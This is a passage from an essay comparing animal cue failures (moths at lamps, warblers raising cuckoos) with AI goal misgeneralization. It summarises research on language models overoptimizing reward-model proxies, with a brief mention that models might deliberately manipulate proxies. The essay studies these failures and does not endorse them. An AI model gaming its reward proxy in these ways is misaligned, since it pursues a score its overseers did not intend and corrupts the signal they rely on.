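He also objects that the condition excludes any utility with a lower limit. If utility can never fall below some value, then every feasible state has at least that much, and the feasible states extend downwards without end when one ignores the floors. Fitness has a lower limit, because an animal can't leave fewer than zero offspring and can do only finite harm to its relatives' reproduction, so a theorem about utility that falls without limit can't describe it. Proxies can still fail when utility has a lower limit. For example, if one squeezes $x + y$ into a scale from 0 to 1, the compactness condition no longer holds, but the optimizer still ends up in the same bad corner.

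Neth proposes two replacement conditions:

- **Minimal Balance.** In every best state, at least one feature that the proxy leaves out is above its floor.
- **Actual Balance.** At the start, some feature that the proxy leaves out is above its floor, and every feasible state that puts that feature at its floor is worse than the start.

Under Minimal Balance, maximizing the proxy never leads to the best state. Under Actual Balance, doing so leaves the world worse than it was before. In the example, states with no $y$ have a true value of at most 4.25, so Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), where true value is 6, and fails at (2, 2), where it is 4. Minimal Balance holds in both cases. The optimizer ends about 2.4 below the best state from either start, but it loses 1.75 relative to its starting point from (3, 3) and gains 0.25 from (2, 2). An animal can likewise diverge while doing better than it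 did before, if a better option was open to it.

Both of Neth's results describe the long run. He notes that they give no rate, so they don't show how far an optimizer gets in a lifetime or whether a weak one stops before the damage begins. The model also includes no planning. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat the machine as a black box that raises the proxy, which would also describe selection on cuckoo chicks for louder begging. In the model, the size of the loss depends on how strongly a proxy is optimized, and planning is only one way to optimize it strongly.

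Another result in the same paper supports the view that planners diverge more. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let the person revise the proxy at regular intervals. They assume that the machine wastes nothing and that the person always picks the attributes that yield the most utility per unit of resources. Utility then keeps rising as long as the machine doesn't change the world too much between revisions. Natural selection also revises an animal's proxies, though blindly and only over generations. An animal that changes its surroundings little in its lifetime keeps living in conditions close to those selection last adjusted it for, while people can remake their food and cities within one generation. But changing little protects an animal only from changes it would cause itself. Songbirds now live among changes that people make, and planning lets people make them quickly.

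### A cue that breaks

In both the recommender and Neth's example, the proxy covers part of what matters and the optimizer pushes it too far. An animal's cue is often only correlated with what matters. Thick vegetation, for example, was useful to a nesting bird only because it used to be safer. Neth notes that his framework can accommodate proxies of this kind, but that a proper treatment would need probabilities, which he leaves out. He also assumes that the optimizer causes every change in the world, whereas a distribution shift has an outside cause.

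Suppose a bird inspects several sites and nests in the one with the thickest cover. Cover is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and the chance of raising a brood equals the cover. On average, a bird that inspects two sites succeeds two-thirds of the time, and one that inspects nine succeeds 90% of the time. If a predator that hunts in thick cover then arrives, the chance of success becomes one minus the cover. A bird that settles at random still succeeds half the time, but the success rate falls to a third for the bird that inspects two sites and a tenth for the bird that inspects nine.

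In this example, following the cue harms the bird as soon as it has two sites to compare, so even a little optimization hurts. As in the timing model, an animal that follows its cue more closely loses more, and the bird can be choosy without predicting anything. The loss also depends on the size of the change. If the predator took only a few more broods from thick cover than from thin, even the choosiest bird would lose little.

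### Reward models pushed too far

Experiments on language models have measured the effect of optimizing a proxy more precisely than most studies of animals can. Developers often train these models to score well on a reward model, a network that learns from examples to predict which of two answers people will prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested what happens when a language model is optimized too hard for that score. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels.

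They then optimized against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the training changes the language model itself. They measured how far the answers had moved from those of the original model by $d$, the square root of a standard statistical distance called the KL divergence. The gold score followed these curves:

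$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

With best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at $d = \alpha/\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, so optimization could go further before the language model's answers got worse.

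Best-of-$n$ resembles planning because it compares options by a predicted score before choosing one. Reinforcement learning is more like forming a habit. The gold score rose and then fell under both, so overshooting doesn't depend on comparing options at the moment of action.

The proxy's noise doesn't explain the fall. If the proxy were the true score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both had normal distributions, each extra point of proxy score would still raise the expected true score by

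$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

With equal variances that is half a point, which is disappointing but never harmful. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the fall to answers outside the range on which the proxy was trained. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after length stops helping. Strong optimization then causes its own distribution shift. The choosy bird can't cause such a shift because it only selects among existing sites, but an animal that pursues a cue harder can still end up further from the conditions in which the cue worked.

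Gao and colleagues found that a stronger language model, with 6 billion parameters, did not overshoot more than one with 1.2 billion. The larger model gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. They compared only these two sizes, and they warn that their curves may not hold for models that can manipulate the proxy deliberately.

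*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve seen in reinforcement learning also appears in methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. Models with less capacity relied more heavily on simple features such as length. This is a problem for the idea that weaker systems make milder errors, because a weak system may follow a crude cue more closely than a strong one does. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a much larger gold model of 70 billion parameters, with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They found that performance can either level off or fall once optimization passes a certain budget.

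If optimizing a proxy hard does the damage, one remedy is to optimize less, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several proposals to limit optimization power. Neth's version is to stop whenever true value starts to fall. This requires knowing whether true value is rising or falling, which he thinks is often difficult even for people. An animal can't observe its fitness, so it can't use this rule. If its losses stay small, the cause must be its limited ability, a mild change in conditions, or other drives that pull it away from the proxy.

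### Whether stronger models fail more systematically

The case against planners assumes that they pursue the wrong aim steadily. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested how steady the errors of language models are. They split error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has high bias, and one that gives different wrong answers has high variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". They tested models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and safety-related behaviour, asking each question at least 30 times. The models included Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, which date from 2025 and are no longer the strongest available.

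The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. Differences in question difficulty don't fully explain this, because when the researchers split the answers to each question at the median length, the longer answers were much less consistent but about equally accurate. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest ones tended to be less consistent, although that trend was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that descends step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, so they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

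These results weaken the claim that more deliberation produces steadier pursuit of a wrong aim, but they are less informative about the size of the harm. Error-incoherence is a proportion, so it can rise while total error falls, and an erratic mistake can be as harmful as a consistent one. Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks with clear targets and believe that their models had no seriously misspecified training objective. They worry that if the objective were badly specified, bias would come to dominate as models improve. An animal whose proxy no longer tracks fitness is in a similar position, because pursuing the proxy more accurately makes its behavior more consistently wrong.

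### Brains that mostly served genes

Jacob Cannell, a writer on AI, argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that even human brains, the strongest planners evolution has produced, are a success in terms of reproductive fitness. He scores a species by something like the number of copies of its genes, which puts humans more than 10,000 times above a typical great ape. He adds that if intelligence usually turned animals against reproduction, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier clever species that died out because they stopped having children. He concedes that we could not be here to ask if our own ancestors had failed in this way. The lack of such ruins is also weak evidence because we know of only one species that has built a technological civilization, and it would take many to show a pattern of failure.

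Cannell's argument challenges the view that planning makes divergence large, but his critics reject his measure. They reply that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the species. One commenter imagines a gene that makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than others, while each copy makes every member of the species reproduce slightly less. The gene spreads through the whole population, even if the population then dies out. By this measure, people who could raise more children and choose not to are diverging from fitness, however many humans there are. Cannell answers that selection also acts on larger groups, and that the choice of measure doesn't matter as long as humans aren't a failure by it. But the choice greatly affects how large the divergence is, because a population can grow while many of its members leave far fewer descendants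 than they could.

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller claims more broadly that evolution has closely aligned brains with genes in millions of species. He credits this partly to animals having separate, narrow drives concerning food, mates, predators and disease. A gazelle that wants tender shoots, for example, also fears the lions watching it eat. In Neth's terms, a collection of drives leaves fewer features out of the proxy than a single drive would, and each drive limits how far the others can go. This would keep errors small whether or not an animal plans.

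Miller doesn't find the record reassuring, because the animals alive today come from the lineages that didn't fail. He describes a 1991 simulation by David Ackley and Michael Littman in which creatures inherit a network that rates how well things are going, and learn to act on its ratings. Creatures with an inaccurate network get better at harmful behaviour as they learn, such as running towards predators, and it takes many generations of selection to produce accurate networks. Miller thinks real evolution involved quadrillions of such failures, and concludes that people should be very cautious about aligning AI, since they won't get that many attempts.

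The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that this observation is no evidence either way. Evolution solves every problem through an enormous amount of trial and error, even problems an engineer would find easy, so a large number of failures doesn't show that alignment is difficult. He considered it an open question whether there is a shortcut to a good reward system.

Surviving species will tend to show small errors in the conditions their ancestors lived through, whether or not they plan, because species that made large errors tended to die out. Those small errors are a poor guide to what happens when species meet a predator, lamp or road that their ancestors never encountered.

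## Why moths circle lamps

A moth circling a lamp may be steering for the light, skilfully and to its own harm, like Barnett's imaginary lander heading for a red crater. Or the lamp may disrupt whatever keeps the moth flying straight and level, in which case the moth has lost a skill and is not pursuing anything. The moth's flight path would differ between the two cases, but for decades biologists had very few measurements of how insects move near lamps, because tracking small animals in three dimensions in the dark was too difficult.

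### Explanations before the measurements

The best-known explanation is that moths steer by the moon. The moon is so far away that its direction barely changes as a moth flies, so a moth that keeps it at a constant angle travels in a straight line. A lamp is close, and its direction changes all the time. Suppose the moth keeps the lamp at an angle $\theta$ from its heading. By the time it has moved through an angle $\varphi$ around the lamp, its distance has changed from $r_0$ to

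$$r = r_0\,e^{-\varphi \cot\theta}.$$

This curve is a logarithmic spiral. At 80 degrees, each circuit cuts the moth's distance from the lamp to about a third, and at 30 degrees the moth hits the lamp before completing one circuit. Above 90 degrees the moth spirals outwards, so the theory also predicts that many moths will leave.

Richard Dawkins made this explanation famous in *The God Delusion* (2006), where he argued that religion might be a harmful by-product of something useful. He thought we should ask what useful rule could misfire and send a moth into a candle, not what good the flight does the moth. His answer was steering by the moon. He added that the rule still works on average because moths see the moon far more often than they see candles, and that people don't notice the many moths that steer correctly. This is close to goal misgeneralization, because Dawkins's moth navigates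 as well as ever but ends up in the wrong place.

Other biologists proposed that insects mistake a lamp for a gap in the foliage and try to escape through it, that the lamp's heat attracts them, or that its glare blinds them. *The impact of artificial light at night on nocturnal insects* (Owens and Lewis, 2018) also lists a theory involving dark bands at the border between light and dark, and notes that how well each theory works depends on the species.

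### Backs to the lamp

Fabian, Sondhi and colleagues (2024), in *Why flying insects gather at artificial light*, measured where insects fly near a lamp and how they hold their bodies. In the laboratory, they glued a tiny frame with three reflective markers to each insect's back and released the insect in a cylindrical tent two metres across, with a lamp in the middle. Infrared cameras tracked the markers. The insects were yellow underwing moths, atlas moths and two species of dragonfly, which fly by day and don't usually gather at lamps.

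All of these insects flew mostly at right angles to the direction of the lamp, and few flew straight at it. They also tilted their backs towards it. On an index from −1 (leaning directly away from the lamp) to 1 (leaning directly towards it), the four species scored between 0.79 and 0.84, while common darter dragonflies flying in the dark scored 0.17. Yellow underwings typically banked at 48 degrees near a lamp, compared with 14 degrees under a dim, evenly lit ceiling.

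Biologists already knew of the reflex behind this posture, called the dorsal light response. A flying insect must know which way is up, but most of its other senses detect how fast it is rotating, not which way it is facing. The sky has been brighter than the ground, even at night, for as long as insects have flown. Most flying insects therefore keep their backs to the brightest part of their surroundings.

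This reflex traps insects near lamps because an insect's wings push in a roughly fixed direction relative to its body. When the insect leans towards a lamp beside it, part of its lift pulls it sideways, and it turns. An insect flying level at two metres a second and banked at 45 degrees travels in a circle with a radius of about 40 centimetres. The lamp stays on the inside of the turn, so the insect keeps leaning and turning.

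Fabian and colleagues also filmed wild insects in Costa Rica with a pair of synchronised high-speed cameras. They collected 477 videos, mostly of moths and butterflies, and saw three kinds of unusual flight. Some insects orbited the lamp at a steady speed. Others flew away from it, tilted upwards as their backs turned towards the light, climbed steeply and stalled. Insects that flew directly over a lamp often turned upside down and dived to the ground. Many then righted themselves, climbed above the lamp and flipped again.

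The direction of the light mattered more than its presence. Around a hanging ultraviolet tube, 94% of the videos showed at least one of these behaviours. When the researchers shone the same kind of tube up onto a white sheet overhead, so that the light came down evenly as it does from the sky, only 15% did. Insects flying over a lit sheet on the ground tumbled and crashed.

To test whether the reflex alone could produce all this, Fabian and colleagues simulated an insect whose wings always push in the same direction relative to its body. It turned its back towards both the lamp and the true vertical, and pointed its body along its path, making each correction at a speed proportional to the remaining error. With a single set of values, it orbited, stalled or flipped depending on where it started. They then ran 300 five-second simulations with random values. The median insect got neither closer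 to the lamp nor further from it, but when they removed the response to the lamp, it flew off at 1.85 metres a second. The reflex is therefore enough to hold an insect near a lamp, though other responses may also contribute.

The last experiment tested the moon theory directly. Fabian and colleagues hung two lamps outdoors, waited until an insect was circling one, and then switched to the other. An insect using the lamp as a compass should keep the light on the same side of its body. In 37 of the 70 videos the insect began to circle the new lamp, and in 25 of those it reversed direction. Butterflies account for 23 of the 37, and there is little reason to expect them to steer by the moon. But 9 of the 12 night-flying noctuid moths also reversed direction, so the result doesn't depend on the butterflies.

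| Explanation | What an insect near a lamp should do | What Fabian and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Escape to open sky | Fly straight at the lamp | Most flew across its direction |
| Steering by the moon | Spiral in or out, with the lamp always on the same side | No such spirals, and frequent changes of side |
| Attraction to heat | Ignore lamps that give off little heat | Cool LEDs still trapped insects |
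| Blinding | Fly erratically | Predictable orbits, stalls and flips |

### What the reflex leaves unexplained

These results apply only to insects already close to a lamp, because the field cameras covered a space less than two metres wide. How insects get there is less certain. Fabian and colleagues suggest that lamps may mostly trap insects that happen to be passing, but that a distant lamp brighter than the night sky could also tilt an insect and so steer it closer.

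Moths far from a light may turn away from it. In *Skyglow-Induced Luminance Gradients Influence Orientation in a Migratory Moth* (2025), fall armyworm moths tested outdoors on moonless nights headed for the darker part of the sky, away from the main sources of light pollution. Indoors, when the researchers swapped the dark and bright sides, the moths reversed direction. The moon does help some moths get about, but that doesn't make it the reason they circle lamps. In *The rising moon promotes mate finding in moths* (2022), males released between caged females were more likely to reach one within eight minutes if the moon was up.

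A low moon, a dawn horizon or the open side of a forest edge can be brighter than the sky overhead, yet insects fly past them without circling or falling over. Fabian and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that insects' eyes may adjust separately to bright and dark areas. They also can't explain why three oleander hawkmoths ignored the researchers' lamps in 71 recorded flights, when lamps outdoors readily trap the same species.

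In *Pulsed artificial light at night alters moth flight behaviour* (2024), Fabusova, Gaston and Troscianko released 428 wild moths of 64 species, one at a time. They exposed most of them to a ten-second pulse of light from about a metre away, to mimic a passing car. In the dark, 86% flew straight up, but after a pulse only 37% did, and many of the rest flew erratically or into the light. Erratic flight often began almost at once, without any approach to the lamp. They thought this might not fit the idea that moths turn their backs to a light, fly towards it and then become blinded. But the reflex in the simulation doesn't require an approach, because it tilts an insect as soon as light reaches it. Their observation is therefore a better argument against attraction followed by dazzle than against the reflex, although they couldn't rule out temporary blindness as a cause of the erratic flight.

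A laboratory study of greater wax moths gives a better reason to think that some moths are attracted to light itself. Jägerbrand, Andersson and Nilsson Tengelin (2023), in *Dose–effects in behavioural responses of moths to light*, put the moths one at a time into a dark box with an adjustable lamp at one end. None flew directly to the lamp, and only about a quarter flew at all, but they walked on it more often when it was brighter. A reflex that tilts flying insects can't explain the walking. However, the moths came from pet shops, and the increase in the proportion that walked on the lamp at all fell just short of statistical significance. *Citizen science reveals temporally structured insect attraction and mitigation efficacy* (2026), a study of road lighting in a German village, still describes flight to light as "a riddle" that may differ between species.

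### A wrong aim or a loss of control

Most of the evidence is against moths aiming to reach the light, the obvious goal if their behavior is a case of goal misgeneralization. Insects with that goal would fly at the light and gather below a lit sheet overhead, but insects in the field flew on underneath. Orbiting insects dispersed when the wind gusted. In 33 of the 70 switching trials, the insect didn't approach the second lamp.

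An insect that stalls or falls upside down isn't competently pursuing anything either, because its flight control has failed. It is more like Hubinger and colleagues' maze program, which might wander when faced with blue doors, than Barnett's lander, which flies smoothly to a crater.

One can reply that the reflex still turns the insect's back to the brightest region about as well as it ever did, but that region is no longer overhead. On this view, selection favoured staying upright, and the insect competently pursues a proxy for that by keeping a bright region behind its back.

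Both descriptions are accurate, because one is about the whole flight and the other about one part of the mechanism. The reply is partly supported by the test used on Barnett's lander, which is whether a proposed aim predicts behaviour in untried conditions. "Keep your back to the brightest region" predicts what insects do beside a bulb, above a lit sheet and below one, while "reach the light" gets most of these wrong. But the aim covers only posture. The lander crosses the ground to get to its crater, whereas nothing suggests that a moth seeks out something bright to turn its back on. Calling the reflex a goal therefore adds little to a description of the reflex. Some species may still seek light, given the wax moths that walked on the lamp.

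The argument that divergence needs no planning therefore needs a correction, though it still holds. It assumed that the moth's response still works and brings the moth to the light. The tilt does still work, but it only occasionally takes the moth there. The moth still counts as diverging, because it follows a cue that used to indicate which way was up and can lose fitness by doing so. But its behavior is weak evidence for goal misgeneralization.

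### What a lamp costs a moth

A trapped insect may circle until a bat eats it or it falls to the ground exhausted. *Light-emitting diode street lights reduce last-ditch evasive manoeuvres by moths* (Wakefield, Stone and colleagues, 2015) cites an estimate that a third of the flying insects attracted to artificial lights die. Wakefield and colleagues played recorded bat calls to wild moths flying within five metres of a street light. When the light was off, 60% of the moths dived to escape, but only 24% did when it was on. The researchers suggest that the light may make moths behave as they do by day, when fewer bats are hunting and reacting to every ultrasonic noise would waste energy. A lamp could therefore put a moth at greater risk from bats even if the moth never circled it.

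In *Shedding light with harmonic radar*, Degen, Storms and colleagues (2024) tracked individual moths to find out how often they fly to street lights. Each moth carried a transponder weighing about a hundredth of a gram, which let the radar follow it for up to a kilometre. According to Degen's (2024) notes to the data, all the moths were males, released one at a time at the centre of a ring of six sodium street lights, each 85 metres away. On each night, the lights were on for about half of the flights. The team tracked 95 moths from three species of hawkmoth and one species of lappet moth, according to the University of Würzburg's *Light Pollution Disturbs Moths Even in the Dark* (2024).

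The researchers had expected most of the moths to fly to a light, but only 4% did. Fabian and colleagues give the count as 2 out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 14%. If the risk were 4% on every flight, a third of the moths would go to a light within ten flights. If a third of those died, about one moth in nine would die this way, though that calculation combines estimates from different insects and different lamps.

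Degen and colleagues also found effects on moths that never went to a light. The street lights made the flights of both hawkmoths and lappet moths more winding, and on moonless nights they acted as a barrier to lappet moths. This could delay a male or keep him from finding a mate, but the experiment measured flight paths, not reproduction.

Caterpillar counts come closer to measuring offspring. *Street lighting has detrimental impacts on local insect populations* (Boyes, Evans and colleagues, 2021) compared roadsides in southern England that had had street lights for at least five years with similar unlit stretches at least 60 metres away. Lit hedgerows had 47% fewer caterpillars, and lit grass margins had 33% fewer. Councils had chosen where to put the lights, so the study was not randomised, but Boyes and colleagues matched the sites carefully and checked that vegetation and nearby buildings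 didn't explain the difference.

Boyes and colleagues doubt that flight to light is the main cause. White LEDs attract about as many moths as sodium lamps, or slightly fewer, but losses were greater under LEDs. Most of the hedgerow caterpillars also belonged to weak-flying species or to winter moths whose females usually can't fly. Boyes and colleagues think moths probably lay fewer eggs in lit places, and they mention more attacks by parasites and tougher food plants as other possible causes. If a lamp toughens the grass a caterpillar eats, the caterpillar's parents lose offspring without following a misleading cue, so the 47% can't serve as an estimate of divergence.

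A large local loss can still be a small national one. Boyes and colleagues estimate that street lights directly illuminate 1.1% of the land in the region they studied, excluding roads and built-up surfaces. If caterpillars were evenly spread and the lights removed 47% of those on the lit land, the region would lose about 0.5% of its caterpillars. They conclude that direct light from street lamps has probably played a minor part in the long-term decline of moths in Britain, though they expect the harm to grow as lighting spreads.

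### Whether selection reduces the error

If lamps kill moths before they breed, and some of the differences in their attraction to light are inherited, selection should weaken that attraction where lamps are common. Altermatt and Ebert (2016), in *Reduced flight-to-light behaviour of moth populations exposed to long-term urban light pollution*, tested this with spindle ermine moths. They collected young caterpillars from places in Switzerland and France that had been brightly lit for decades and from dark rural areas, and raised them in the same laboratory conditions. They released the adults at the opposite end of a large cage from a light trap and counted how many it had caught after eight hours. Moths from the lit places were 30% less likely to fly to the light.

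The University of Basel attributed the result to natural selection and suggested that the moths might be safer but less mobile. Later measurements of the same moths, which had been kept frozen, support the idea that they move around less. Van de Schoot, Merckx and colleagues (2024) found in *Evolutionary change in flight-to-light response in urban moths* that moths from the lit places had smaller wings, and that smaller-winged moths were less likely to have flown to the light. The difference in wing area was only about 4% in males and 2% in females, so wings may be only part of the explanation.

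The cage test can't distinguish moths with a weaker reflex from moths that fly less, because both would be less likely to reach the trap. If city moths fly less, selection may have reduced the error by reducing flight in general, which could make it harder for them to find mates or new spindle trees. They may also have smaller wings for reasons unrelated to lamps. Van de Schoot and colleagues point out that moths that stay put may do better when suitable trees are scattered among buildings. Selection can't easily remove the reflex itself if moths still need it to stay upright.

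The difference may not be entirely genetic either. The caterpillars had spent their first weeks outdoors, and their mothers had lived in the city, so early conditions or effects passed on through the egg could have changed them. *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks under artificial light at night* (Tüzün, De Meester and Hölker, 2025) describes how researchers can rule out such effects by raising animals for several generations in the same conditions. Latticed heath moths raised this way showed no inherited difference between city and country in how night lighting affects their dormancy. In spotted wing drosophila, a fruit fly, lighting still affected city flies less in the fourth generation. Spindle ermine moths would need to be raised the same way before anyone could attribute the whole 30% to selection.

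## Why birds raise cuckoos and cowbirds

A reed warbler raising a cuckoo is a closer match to goal misgeneralization than a moth at a lamp. The warbler spends several weeks catching insects and carrying them to the cuckoo as well as it would for its own brood, whereas the moth loses control of its flight.

*Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (Davies, 1999) describes how a female common cuckoo gets warblers to raise her chick. She comes to their nest late in the afternoon, while they are still laying, takes out one of their eggs and lays her own in its place, in under ten seconds. Her egg needs one day less incubation than theirs, so it usually hatches first. A few hours later the chick, still naked and blind, pushes everything else out of the nest. The warblers feed it in the nest for about 20 days and for another two weeks after it leaves, even when it weighs six times as much as they do.

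The warblers lose a whole clutch, typically four eggs, and about five weeks in which they might have bred again. Most reed warblers have only one or two summers to breed, according to the University of Cambridge, so one cuckoo can deprive a pair of much of the young they would ever have produced. Medina and colleagues (2017) note that most cuckoos cause the death of the host's young, as do honeyguides, a family of birds related to woodpeckers. The brown-headed cowbird of North America often does its hosts less harm, because its chick grows up beside their own, some of which may survive.

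### Which cues make a warbler feed

A single cuckoo chick gets as much food as a whole brood of warblers. In *Nestling cuckoos, Cuculus canorus, exploit hosts with begging calls*, Davies, Kilner and Noble (1998) first tested whether the chick's size explains this. They replaced warbler broods with a single blackbird or song thrush chick that weighed as much as a cuckoo chick. The warblers fed it only about as much as they would feed one chick of their own.

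The researchers then tested the effect of the chicks' calls. A lone warbler chick calls about 0.3 times a second, and a whole brood can reach about 3.6. A lone cuckoo calls about 5.6 times a second and sounds to people like a nest full of hungry warblers. Blackbird and thrush chicks call only about once a second. When a loudspeaker beside the blackbird or thrush played cuckoo calls, the warblers brought it as much food as they bring a cuckoo. A recording of a warbler brood had the same effect. Warblers feeding their own young also worked harder when they heard cuckoo calls or the calls of a brood, but not when they heard a single extra warbler chick.

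In *Signals of need in parent-offspring communication and their exploitation*, Kilner, Noble and Davies (1999) found that warbler parents combine the sight of open mouths with the sound of calling, which lets them judge a brood's needs more accurately than either signal alone. A cuckoo chick can show only one open mouth, but its fast calling makes up for the missing ones.

Like Barnett's lander, the warbler has an aim that predicts its behaviour in conditions it has never met. "Match the feeding to the mouths and calls in the nest" correctly predicts what it does with a thrush chick and a loudspeaker, whereas "raise my own young" does not. The moth only holds a posture, but the warbler hunts, carries food back and changes its pace as the calls change. These skills served its ancestors because the chicks calling in a warbler's nest were nearly always warblers. None of the experiments suggests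 that the warbler compares what will happen if it feeds the chick with what will happen if it stops.

### Whether the chick is a supernormal stimulus

Some birds prefer an exaggerated object to the natural one. When the ethologist Niko Tinbergen gave an oystercatcher a choice between its own egg and a giant model, the bird tried to sit on the model. Davies describes experiments by Baerends and Drent in which herring gulls preferred a model egg that was slightly larger and more finely speckled than their own. Cuckoo eggs also tend to be larger and more finely speckled than their hosts' eggs, though this may be a coincidence.

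Birds can respond to eggs very crudely. Greylag geese will typically roll any egg-shaped object near the nest into it. Selection by cuckoos seems to make birds more discriminating. *Dynamics of evolutionary succession and coordination between opposite adaptations in cuckoo hosts* compared two related Asian songbirds. Magpie-robins, which cuckoos parasitise more heavily, rejected about half of the odd-looking model eggs and retrieved none from outside the nest. Shamas rejected 13% to 23% and retrieved 13%.

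The cuckoo chick's bright red mouth is an obvious candidate for a supernormal feature. In *The red gape of the nestling cuckoo*, Noble, Davies and colleagues (1999) tested this by reddening the mouths of robin, dunnock and reed warbler nestlings. The parents gave red-mouthed chicks no more food than the others in the same nest, and reddening the mouths of whole broods of reed warblers had no effect on feeding either.

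The cuckoo chick's call is a better candidate for an exaggerated signal, since no single warbler chick calls nearly as fast. But the warblers feed a cuckoo at about the same rate as an average brood of their own, although they will work harder for a while if someone adds chicks to the nest. Davies suggests that a cuckoo may gain nothing by begging for more, because its hosts haven't evolved to sustain a higher rate of feeding. If he is right, selection stops exaggerating the call well before it would exhaust the host.

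The cuckoo's begging call doesn't make every bird feed more. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, played cuckoo calls beside the nests of barn swallows in northeastern China, where cuckoos seldom parasitize swallows. They expected the swallows to feed more. Males instead fed less when they heard cuckoos raised by either swallows or Oriental reed warblers, and females fed less when they heard cuckoos raised by reed warblers. The size of the effect is uncertain because the cuckoo recordings were a few decibels quieter than those of swallow chicks, and the swallow-raised cuckoo calls all came from one chick. But the calls did not raise feeding, as they should have if no parent could resist them.

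Cuckoos that use different hosts also call differently. Butchart, Kilner and colleagues (2003) compared the young of four hosts (reed warblers, great reed warblers, dunnocks and meadow pipits) with the cuckoos raised in their nests. The cuckoos didn't copy the notes of the hosts' chicks, but their rate of calling varied with how each host responds to its own young. The cuckoo exaggerates one cue enough to make up for another that it lacks, and the right amount depends on the host, so "supernormal" describes only part of what it does.

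### When accepting the egg is the best rule

Warblers could avoid raising a cuckoo by throwing out its egg, and sometimes they do. In Davies's experiments with model eggs, they rejected eggs unlike their own at 69% of nests. But they accepted 97% of models that resembled their own eggs and 81% of real cuckoo eggs, perhaps because they risk throwing out their own eggs by mistake.

Take an invented host that lays four eggs. Cuckoos parasitise a share $p$ of nests, removing one egg each time. A host that never rejects an egg raises four young from a nest without a cuckoo and none from a nest with one, so it averages $4(1-p)$. A host that rejects suspicious eggs throws out the cuckoo's egg with probability $q$ and then has three eggs left. If it fails, it raises none. It also has false alarms, and throws out $e$ of its own eggs, on average, from each nest that has no cuckoo. Its average is

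$$(1-p)(4-e) + 3qp,$$

so rejection pays when

$$3qp > e(1-p).$$

If $q$ and $e$ are both 0.5, rejecting eggs is better for the host than accepting them only when cuckoos parasitise more than 25% of nests. If the cuckoo's egg is a poor copy, so that $q$ is 0.95 and $e$ is 0.05, the threshold falls to about 2%. If a very good copy cuts $q$ to 0.2 while $e$ stays at 0.5, the threshold is about 45%. A better copy therefore fools individual hosts and can also change which rule is best for them.

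Davies made the same kind of calculation in 1996 with Michael Brooke and Alex Kacelnik, using figures from real reed warblers. When faced with a good copy, a warbler that rejects an egg picks the wrong one 30% of the time and ends up with a cuckoo. In the other 70% it removes the right egg but cracks half an egg of its own, on average, so it keeps 2.5. That gives it 1.75 eggs from a parasitised nest. In an unparasitised nest it makes the same errors in 30% of cases and loses 1.2 eggs each time, which leaves about 3.6. The two rules then compare as follows:

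| Share of nests with a cuckoo | Average eggs kept if the host accepts | Average eggs kept if the host rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 3.76 | 3.49 |
| 19% | 3.24 | 3.25 |
| 22% | 3.12 | 3.19 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 2.68 |

Accepting and rejecting a good copy work equally well for a reed warbler when cuckoos parasitise about 19% of nests. Below that rate, accepting is better. Cuckoos parasitised 22% of nests at a study site in the English fens in 1985, 9% there in 1986, and 6% across Britain as a whole, so accepting is usually the better rule.

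A warbler that accepts eggs at 6% parasitism is not diverging from fitness. Its cue is imperfect, so it makes errors even if it is perfectly adapted, as in the timing model. A pair that feeds a cuckoo fares very badly, but at that rate accepting does better on average than rejecting. Acceptance becomes divergence only above the threshold, and even then a better rule might recover only a small part of the loss. In the 22% year, the average accepting pair lost 0.88 of an egg to cuckoos, but would have saved only 0.07 of an egg by rejecting.

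Warblers also adjust to the risk of parasitism. When the researchers put a stuffed cuckoo on the nest, rejection rose to 56%. It did not reach 100%, which makes sense because cuckoos sometimes inspect a nest without laying. At Wicken Fen, the main study site, parasitism fell from 22% in 1985 to between 2% and 6% in 1995–97, and the share of nests where warblers rejected odd-looking eggs fell from 75% to 25%. Davies thinks this was too fast for genetic change. Lindholm (1999), in *Phenotypic plasticity in Reed Warbler defence against brood parasitism*, also found more rejection where there were more cuckoos, across four British populations.

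### Why hosts that check eggs accept the chick

Why warblers raise cuckoo chicks is harder to explain than why they accept cuckoo eggs, because a young cuckoo looks nothing like a young warbler. Lotem (1993), in *Learning to recognize nestlings is maladaptive for cuckoo Cuculus canorus hosts*, argued that learning to recognise their own chicks would do warblers more harm than good. Birds that recognise their own eggs learn what they look like from the nest the first time they breed. If a cuckoo hatched in that first nest and threw out everything else, a bird that learned to recognise its chicks the same way would learn that its young look like cuckoos, and would reject its own young for the rest of its life.

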